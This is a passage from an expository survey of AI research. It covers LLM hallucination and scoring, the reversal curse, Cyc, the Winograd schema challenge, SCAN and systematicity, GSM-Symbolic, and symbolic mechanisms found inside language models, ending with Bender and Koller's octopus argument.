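Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to next-token training. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays don't, so the model must have seen each one, preferably often. They prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by always saying that it doesn't know, but then it would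 no longer fit its training text, where people usually state birthdays with confidence.

Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

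p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%. o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and GPT-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, so it misses this difference and ranks o4-mini slightly higher. AA-Omniscience, a harder test that the firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2025, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Only three of the models in the original study gave more right answers than wrong ones. Those models are now a year old, and the questions were meant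 to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often people get false answers in ordinary use.

If Cyc has no assertion about Kalai's birthday and no rule that yields one, it finds no argument for any date and does not make one up. It can still repeat a false assertion that somebody entered. Because it answers only from its assertions and rules, it would also have no answer to most of the questions that people ask a chatbot.

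### Learning a fact in one direction

LLMs can also fail to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it, which once looked like proof that they do not store facts at all. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then complete the sentence in the order they had seen, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

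This cannot happen in Cyc, because the assertion composer(Hawthorne, AbyssalMelodies) matches a question that leaves either the name or the title blank, just as the rule about moose and mice works whichever animal comes first. Next-token training adjusts the weights to predict the title from the name, but the formula does not reward predicting the name from the title.

The curse is narrower than its name suggests. Berglund and colleagues noted that a model can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. The model can therefore make the inference, but has difficulty recalling the fact from its weights. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta largely removed the problem in their tests by also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact. A reasoning model can sometimes get round it by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents. The original test is of little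 use with 2026 models, because so many people have written about its best-known example, Tom Cruise and his mother, that a model may have memorised the answer.

### Sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI

Lenat and Marcus set out sixteen capabilities that they think any general AI should have before people trust it where mistakes are costly. They fall into six groups:

| Group | Capabilities | Example |
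|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy, abduction (inferring the best explanation) | A janitor sees chairs like last night's and assumes they are the same ones |
| Precise meaning | Quantifiers, words like "believes" and "hopes", contexts | Standing up to cheer suits a football game but not a lecture |
| Changing one's mind | Revising defaults, weighing arguments for and against | Choosing a college, which has no single right answer |
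| Knowing oneself and others | Explanation, knowledge of one's own knowledge, theory of mind | Repeated "why?" questions lead back to basic facts with known sources |
| Conduct | Explicit ethics | Everyone affected can inspect the principles |
| Practical needs | Speed, language and physical skills, broad knowledge | Replying within about a quarter of a second in conversation |

The list has no thresholds, so deciding whether a model qualifies takes some judgement. Language models clearly meet the requirements for broad knowledge, conversational language and, for most purposes, speed. Lenat and Marcus conceded most of this in 2023, saying that Cyc was behind chatbots on all three.

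For deduction, they ask that a system reason as deeply as people generally do. The best models meet that requirement, since GPT-5's longest lift plan is well beyond what most people could work out unaided. But these models failed abruptly on larger puzzles, so they are less dependable than the word "trustworthy" suggests.

Theory of mind means keeping track of what other people know and want. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but had trouble spotting a faux pas. This is good evidence that it has the basic skill, at least in short written stories. Its skill at analogy, abduction and weighing arguments is harder to judge, because a fluent answer can be difficult to mark right or wrong.

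Models meet some other requirements only in part. They can revise a conclusion when a user supplies new information, but their weights don't change, so the next user may get the old answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini can decline questions, which is progress towards recognising gaps in its knowledge, but it still answered about a quarter of SimpleQA incorrectly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models to follow, but people have to test whether a model follows them. In a rule base, such a principle could be one of the expressions the program reasons with.

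Current models fall furthest short on explanation. Lenat and Marcus want every fact in an answer to have a known source, which a model answering from its weights can't provide. A model can also search for documents and cite them, which gives the reader something to check, but the citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the document.

Since Cyc and LLMs have nearly opposite weaknesses, Lenat and Marcus propose combining them, an idea that Marcus has since applied to coding agents. Cyc could search for arguments against an LLM's output, or generate billions of obvious truths for it to train on. The LLM could help with the old bottleneck by translating English into CycL. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object instead of the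 person doing so. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from the English.

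## Common sense in language: the Winograd schemas

To know whose head was wet when somebody led a horse into a barn, a reader has to work out what "its" refers to. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using puzzles of this kind to test whether machines understand language. The best-known one is a pair of sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
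- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second, although only one word has changed. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema. Levesque and his two co-developers thought a machine would need common sense to pass the test, most likely in the form of explicit facts and rules. By 2019, language models were scoring 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which both co-developers helped write, concluded that passing the test had not shown common sense.

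### A program that understood a table of blocks

The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. SHRDLU held typed conversations in English about a simulated robot arm and a table with blocks, pyramids and a box. It stored the scene as symbolic facts (B1 is a block, B1 is red) and had procedures for changing the scene and drawing conclusions about it.

Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* how his program SHRDLU handled "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence could refer to a pyramid already on a block or a block already in the box. SHRDLU first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase and searched its facts for such an object. It found none, so it went back, took "the blue pyramid" on its own and read the rest as the destination. SHRDLU could also learn words. After a user defined a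 "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one on request.

Winograd chose a tiny world because he could not give a program everything that people bring to a conversation. He acknowledged what this left out. For example, a speaker might say, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" means the table, because nobody mends a Coke bottle. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, because nobody polishes a broken table. A program would have to know about toolboxes and polish and assume that the speaker's two remarks are connected. SHRDLU had only the most primitive version of that assumption. One person could write down all the relevant facts about a table of blocks, but extending the method to ordinary conversation would have required something like Cyc.

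### Why word statistics were not supposed to work

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the test rewards evasion and jokes, and that judges can disagree about the result. A Winograd schema has one obvious answer, and a program can grade the response.

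The pairing was meant to stop programs from succeeding through simple shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%. A program that relies on any other clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes will also average 50%.

That word can give the answer away by itself, so the designers ruled out pairs where it does. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", "they" must mean the women, since pills cannot be pregnant. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", people associate racecars with speed, so the designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of text would not help much. In one example,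 "Joan made sure to thank Susan for all the help she had given", changing "given" to "received" changes the answer even though the two verbs appear in very similar contexts.

They therefore believed that a system had to work out what was going on in the sentence. They thought an approach using explicit knowledge, with procedures for reasoning about it, was most likely to succeed. But the rules did not require this approach, and they wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

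They consider clues from the changed word and clues from the rest of the sentence, but overlook the two in combination. "Big" may be no more common near "trophy" than near "suitcase". But after the words "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too", "big" is far more likely than "small". Counting phrases on Google can't reveal this, since almost nobody has written that exact sentence. A statistical model could still learn it from sentences about other things that didn't fit into other containers, if it generalised well enough.

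### Knowledge-based programs and the 2016 contest

Most early programs worked in three stages, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020). The programs turned the sentence into a formal structure, looked for relevant background knowledge in a knowledge base or through a search engine, and applied a reasoning method to the result. For the trophy sentence, the relevant knowledge might be a rule that something too big for a container does not fit into it.

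Reasoning was easier to automate than supplying the inputs it needed. An algorithm that Arpit Sharma published in 2019 solved 240 of 285 schema sentences (84%) when a person supplied the formal structure and the background knowledge, but only 120 when programs had to supply both. This is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again, with the added difficulty of translating English into logic. A related system from 2015 declined to answer when it found no basis for choosing. On one set of schemas that crowd workers wrote online, it got 38% right and 36% wrong and left the rest unanswered, so the answers it gave were hardly better than chance.

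The only contest took place at an AI conference on 11 July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz record the outcome on a web page also called *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Because schemas are slow to write, the first round used 60 pronoun problems taken or adapted from books and newspapers, without twin sentences. In one from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it had been her own, so "she" can't be the mother. Some pronouns had more than two possible referents, and guessing would have scored 45%.

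The four entrants scored 58.3%, 48.3%, 45.0% and 31.7%. Nobody won a prize, and the organisers cancelled the second round, which would have used real schemas. According to the post-mortem, most of the losing programs were knowledge-based and contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples.

*Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems in Winograd* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning program, which used knowledge differently. A network learned a vector for each word from Wikipedia, under constraints that kept the vectors of related words close. For instance, the network was penalised unless "win" was closer to "happy" than to an unrelated word. A second network, trained on ordinary pronoun problems, then used these vectors to choose a referent. In later experiments, constraints from three knowledge bases raised the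 score from 32 to 40 of the 60 problems. Explicit knowledge helped, but only by adjusting a statistical system. Liu and colleagues left out Cyc because its formal language would have been difficult to use in their program.

### Choosing the more probable sentence

A language model needs no special machinery to attempt a schema. Someone replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two results:

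- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because **the trophy** is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because **the suitcase** is too big.

Since every token counts towards a sentence's probability, a model may prefer a sentence just because it contains a more common noun. A variant therefore counts only the words after the candidate, and chooses the trophy if

p("is too big" | "… because the trophy") > p("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

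To solve the whole schema, the model must reverse this preference when "small" replaces "big".

Researchers could also fine-tune a model by training it further on solved pronoun problems, so that the right candidate becomes more probable than the wrong one. The table shows accuracy on the 273 sentences that most studies used.

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The contest winner's method | 52.8% |
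| 2018 | Hand-written rules with automatic searches for knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 88.3% |

People scored about 92% on a selection of the same schemas. The lowest scores in the table mean little because the set has only 273 sentences. If ten programs guess at random, the best of them has more than a one-in-three chance of exceeding 55%. Random guessing could not produce 90%. GPT-3's result is the more impressive of the last two because the model came close to RoBERTa without any training aimed at pronoun puzzles.

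### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A model could have reached such scores without the reasoning the designers intended. Some schemas were not Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Association alone could suggest the answer, since people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273, and models often did much better on them than on the rest. But a program that solved all 37 by association and guessed the others would score only about 57%.

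The answers had also leaked. Davis first put schemas online around 2010, and models train on text from the web. Levesque and colleagues had warned that the test would work only while the answers were not posted there. Leakage cannot explain everything, because the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 85.6% on a separate test of unpublished schemas, not far below its 90.1%. But the leak matters more now, after so many years of discussion, and a current model's score on the original sentences is almost worthless as evidence.

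In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for several problems at once. For example, they gave credit only if a model solved both sentences of a pair, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The models' performance dropped significantly under the stricter conditions, and they attributed much of the apparent progress to lenient scoring, leftover clues and leakage. Kocijan and colleagues point out, however, that this analysis concentrated on fine-tuned models and does not cover the later success of models without fine-tuning.

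WinoGrande was an attempt to build a test without shortcuts. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems and filtered them automatically. They used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a vector and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection. If more than three-quarters of the classifiers solved a problem, it became a candidate for removal, on the assumption that its wording contained a clue to the answer. About 12,000 problems survived.

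The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues counted that 56% of the surviving problems had no twin, so they lacked the protection that pairing gives against one-sided clues. Some were also badly written, such as one that asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square just after mentioning "square tablecloths". RoBERTa first scored 79.1% on the new test, and by 2021 a larger model had reached 91.3%, close to the 94% that people score. WinoGrande's most lasting effect on the original challenge may have been to supply the training problems that took RoBERTa past 90% on it.

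### What the designers got wrong

Kocijan and colleagues concede several problems with the schemas. They were harder to write than the designers had assumed, and Davis managed only about three an hour. The designers also had no precise way to check whether a schema met their conditions, because whether it is "Google-proof" depends on which text is searched and how. The collection was narrow, with only one schema about what one person thinks of another's beliefs and hardly any that drew on practical crafts or farming.

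Some colleagues had predicted the outcome. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would attract clever engineers whose brute-force techniques would not address the problem of understanding. Eduard Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the fine-tuned BERT system in the table.

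The post-mortem concludes that the schemas were natural for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. A fine-tuned model may seem to use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones when choosing a pronoun's referent, but fail to use it when planning how to load a container. There was some direct evidence of such a gap. Models that had chosen the right referent often could not pick the right explanation for their answer when researchers showed them several. Most of the other evidence consists of mistakes by systems of that period and is now dated. For instance, GPT-4 has since matched people at recognising false beliefs, an area the schemas barely touched.

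The scores show that a model can resolve these pronouns without anyone writing down commonsense knowledge for it, which is further evidence against the design claim. Kocijan and colleagues also say it was a mistake to think that the task requires such knowledge at all. The scores do not establish this, because the models may have learned the knowledge from text.

Both the test and the forecast rested on the assumption that any system that solves the schemas must use common sense, because people do. If that were true, a high score would prove common sense, and a system without it would fail. The designers most likely took common sense to mean explicit knowledge, so they expected statistical systems to fail. When one passed, they had to give up the assumption, and with it their reason for treating a pass as proof. Similar caution applies to predicting that a task needs symbols just because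 nobody can think of another way to do it.

Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense, because someone can always train a system on more questions of the same kind. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken instructions, though these are much harder to mark. The designers had considered also asking for explanations, but decided against it because they saw no clear way to grade them. Kocijan and colleagues admit that their paper would probably have been about the difficulty of grading if the designers had required explanations.

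## Recombining known parts: the SCAN commands and renamed word problems

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain human thought unless they contained symbols. Their argument started from how easily people recombine familiar parts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Researchers later tested machines for this ability. Networks failed the early tests badly, but language models do much better, and some contain mechanisms that resemble symbols.

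### From a phrase book to a language of thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. For them, the ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand certain others, a property that Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. The argument runs as follows:

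1. Language is systematic because sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, "loves" is a verb, and a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase make a sentence, then "the girl loves John" is a sentence whenever "John loves the girl" is.
2. Thought is systematic too, and not only in people. Fodor and Pylyshyn bet that few animals could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square.
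3. The best explanation is that thoughts also have parts, and that these two thoughts are made of the same ones.
4. A typical network of the time had no such parts. It might have one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", but those units would be no more closely related to each other than to a unit for "has a handle". Nothing about the network would make the ability to think one thought bring the other with it.

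*Systematicity redux*, a later philosophy paper, presents the conclusion as a dilemma. A network that cannot explain systematicity is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system is not an alternative to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of the hardware that symbols run on.

This is a fairly modest version of the structure claim. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical machine needs explicit structures for its program to work on, but not explicit rules, since the whole program can be wired in. The weak point is step 3, which they defend partly by saying that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". The designers of the Winograd schemas made the same kind of inference when they could not see how a machine would pass without common sense. Step 2 is also less secure than it looks, because people are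 not perfectly systematic. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is valid.

### Binding a name to a role

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product, the formula that McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, later fitted to language models. In this scheme, "John" and "the girl" are fillers, and "lover" and "loved" are the roles they can occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector, for example:

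- John: (1, 2)
- the girl: (3, 1)
- lover: (1, 1)
- loved: (1, −1)

To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a small grid. Adding up the grids gives the whole thought:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: John loves the girl | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
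| For comparison: the girl loves John | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

We can recover John from the sum even though none of its four numbers stands for him. To find the lover in "John loves the girl", we multiply each row by the lover vector and add the products. The top row gives 4 − 2 = 2 and the bottom row gives 3 + 1 = 4. We then divide both results by 2, which is the lover vector multiplied by itself in the same way, and get (1, 2), the vector for John. The same procedure with the loved vector gives (3, 1), the vector for the girl. The results are exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles.

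A network that used this scheme would be systematic, because any filler can go into any role. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that it merely implemented a symbol system. Smolensky answered that real networks would only approximate a symbol system, and that the difference matters. Other researchers proposed their own networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

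Smolensky had designed these vectors by hand, and he wrote in 1990 that existing learning methods did not seem powerful enough for a network to develop such a scheme on its own.

### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks learn to recombine parts. They built SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands, each made from a vocabulary of 13 words and paired with a sequence of actions. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump after run" means RUN JUMP. A short program with one rule per word can translate every command into actions.

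Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and were then the standard design for translation. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks were almost perfect. In the "jump" split, the training set contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the commands that did not use it, such as "walk twice" and "run and look". The networks were then tested on commands like "jump twice". A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" needs no further examples, but the best network got about 1% right. In another test, the commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and the best network got about 21% right.

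The "jump" split tests Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim less directly than it seems to. "Jump" never combined with another word in the training data, so a learner without prior expectations could reasonably conclude that it never does. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) similarly attributes the networks' failure to memorising biases that were present in the data. It also reports that performance on "jump" improved substantially when one part of a recurrent network handled what each word means and another handled how words are arranged.

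Other follow-ups had mixed results. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, kept combinations such as "jump around right" out of training, though their words had all appeared in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably more, but still not in the way the rules would predict. Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, report that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and proposes reversing the task so that the network must recover the command from the actions.

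In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a version of GPT-3 on SCAN. They gave it 14 worked examples that showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and build the answer from those. The model got at least 99% right on every split, including the one with longer sequences. With ordinary step-by-step examples it got only about 16%. The model could therefore recombine the parts, but people had shown it how to break up the commands. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so the model may have seen some of it in training.

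### Practice at recombining

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed how they trained it. In their method, called meta-learning for compositionality, the network trains on many small tasks, each with its own invented language, rather than on many examples of one task. Each task gives a few example phrases with their meanings, followed by new phrases to interpret. Because word meanings change from task to task, memorising them doesn't help, and the network can improve only by getting better at working out meanings from the examples and recombining them. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that has already learned "twice" and can understand "to tiktok twice" as soon as it encounters the verb "to tiktok".

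To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni used made-up words that stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as repeating a circle three times. The 25 participants gave the answer the rules required about 80% of the time. Their mistakes followed patterns. For instance, some people translated each word into exactly one circle, even if the word stood for an operation. Of the seven models in the study, only the meta-learning network was both as systematic and as flexible as people. According to Devitt, who wrote NYU's announcement, the network and the participants both outperformed GPT-4 on this task.

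The result shows that a standard network can be systematic, which many readers of Fodor and Pylyshyn had doubted. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are always systematic, and the result does not provide one because it does not show that such a network has to be systematic. The network resembles people partly because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in some of its training answers.

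The network's skill was also narrow. Its error rate on SCAN's "jump" split was below 1%, but it failed completely on commands with longer outputs than it had practised. In the 2025 position paper *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt and colleagues conclude from such limits that the method works only under a very restricted definition of the problem, and that no network has yet learned human-like systematicity. That seems too strong a claim about networks in general, since GPT-3 had already solved the longer commands when given suitable examples.

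### Changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic

A language model may solve a school arithmetic problem because it can combine the steps, or because it has seen a very similar problem. A high score on GSM8K, a popular test with more than 8,000 such problems, doesn't show which, because the questions never change and some may have leaked into training data.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each that need the same steps to solve. Across the 25 models they tested, scores varied between versions, more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Most models also scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

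The researchers also made problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The hardest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the answer is $18. Accuracy fell by a larger amount each time the researchers added a clause.

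The best-known result comes from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185. With such clauses added, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and by about 17.5% for o1-preview. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, did not generally help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally.

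Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used this paper to show why such claims need statistical tests. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question. Its score on a set of 100 questions will then have a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Across 50 sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone. The gaps that Mirzadeh and colleagues highlight are just over 12 points for one model and around 15 for another, so they are not evidence of fragile reasoning.

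The lower average scores are harder to dismiss, because for 21 of the 25 models the original score was on the high side of the range. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those had slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them before. Mirzadeh and colleagues did try to keep the new numbers in a similar range.

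The drops in accuracy on problems like the one about kiwis are far too large to be chance, but they may not show a lack of reasoning. Almost every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis were there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil with real mathematical understanding would not be confused by a change of names, but they did not test any pupils. It would be fairer to say that the models had learned to assume that every number in a word problem matters, which is a real fault in a system that people rely on.

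These figures date from 2024. People still cite them, and nobody seemed to have published a follow-up, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, returns to the test with the leading models of 2026. Renaming barely lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on harder planning tasks, so the best models probably no longer depend much on familiar names. Irrelevant text seems to have remained a problem for longer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that adding sentences such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to mathematics problems more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

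### Variables inside a language model

Researchers can't tell from a score whether a model works with abstract roles or with something messier that usually gives the same answer. To find out, they have to examine the model's internal workings. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model had to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, a task psychologists had earlier given to seven-month-old infants. A prompt might contain "cup fish cup", "tree lamp tree" and then "road milk", which the model should complete with "road". Because the words are arbitrary, associations between them don't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

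A transformer moves information between words through many small components called attention heads. Yang and colleagues found three groups of them that solve the task in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. At the second "cup", they register that this word matches the first one, which makes it an A. What they pass on is mostly the role and not the word.
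- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the roles in the earlier examples. Both examples ended in A, so they predict another A.
- Retrieval heads, in the late layers, find the word that has role A in the current example, "road", and make it the output.

In programming terms, the heads assign values to variables, work out which variable comes next and look up its value.

To check that the early heads carry roles, the researchers compared pairs like "cup fish cup" and "fish cup cup". Both end in "cup", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the heads' output from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one required by the pattern of the prompt they had copied from. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling less important heads in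 the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

This is strong evidence, but only about one simple task in one model. The symbols are imperfect, since the output of the first two groups still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces may explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

### What makes the variables appear

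Nobody designed these heads, but the transformer's designers gave it an attention mechanism well suited to comparing words and looking things up, so the variables might have been partly built in. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the same kind of patterns.

They measured symbolic structure with a "flip rate". They averaged the difference between the network's internal vectors for ABA and ABB over many examples. They then added that average difference to the vector for a single word in a new prompt and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. A high flip rate means the network stores the role in a form that works for any word.

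The variety of the training data made the biggest difference. With 100 different words, the flip rate was 5% when the network first mastered the task, and with 500 or more it was close to 100%. Teaching ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95% with only 100 words. The design of the network hardly affected the flip rate. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and then removed attention. The resulting plain network, a much older type, still had a flip rate of 100%, although it needed about twice as many training steps to master the task.

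Another experiment, by Li and Webb, helps explain the early failures on SCAN. They trained networks on data in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, then swapped the two groups. Networks with a large vocabulary coped with the swap, but those with a small vocabulary failed, even though they had been nearly perfect on familiar prompts. The small-vocabulary networks had learned which words go where, much as the SCAN networks had learned that "jump" stands alone.

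These were small networks on artificial tasks, and they reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern to new words by a different method.

### Who was right

Both sides can cite these results as support. Yang and colleagues see them as support for the old view that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but as evidence against the view that such processing has to be innate. On this reading, the results favour the structure claim and count against the design claim, as the findings of McCoy and colleagues did. The experiments with swapped words come closest to showing that symbols are necessary, because the networks that relied on particular words failed when those words changed roles. However, these experiments cover only a couple of very simple tasks.

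Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably say that the networks had turned out to implement a symbol system, which is one side of their dilemma. McCoy and colleagues resist this conclusion because the symbolic structure in the networks is only approximate. When they edited symbols inside OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it responded as a true symbol system would about 90% of the time. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the model's internal vectors. It got 71% right from the real vectors, but 96% from replacements that followed the tensor-product formula exactly.

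The origin of the training data also complicates the verdict. Engineers did not have to build symbols into the networks, but Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks have shown these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

Structure inside a network also does not guarantee that the network will use a word correctly in a new role. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, and the networks often made errors when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

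## Whether prediction builds a model of the world: Othello and taxi routes

A network can learn to put "hedgehog" into the right role in a sentence without any contact with a hedgehog. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, however much text it gets. Others think that learning to predict text can give a network a world model, an internal representation of the situation the text describes and of how that situation changes. Researchers have tested this on networks trained on board-game moves, taxi directions and planets' positions, because in these cases they know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

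### An octopus on the telegraph line

The argument in Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU*, has three premises:

1. Meaning connects expressions with communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve by using them. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.
2. A language model, in the sense of a system that learns only to predict text, receives expressions and nothing else.
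3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover their connection with intents.

If all three premises are true, a language model cannot learn meaning. The first is a definition and the second describes a kind of training, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Bender and Koller support that premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

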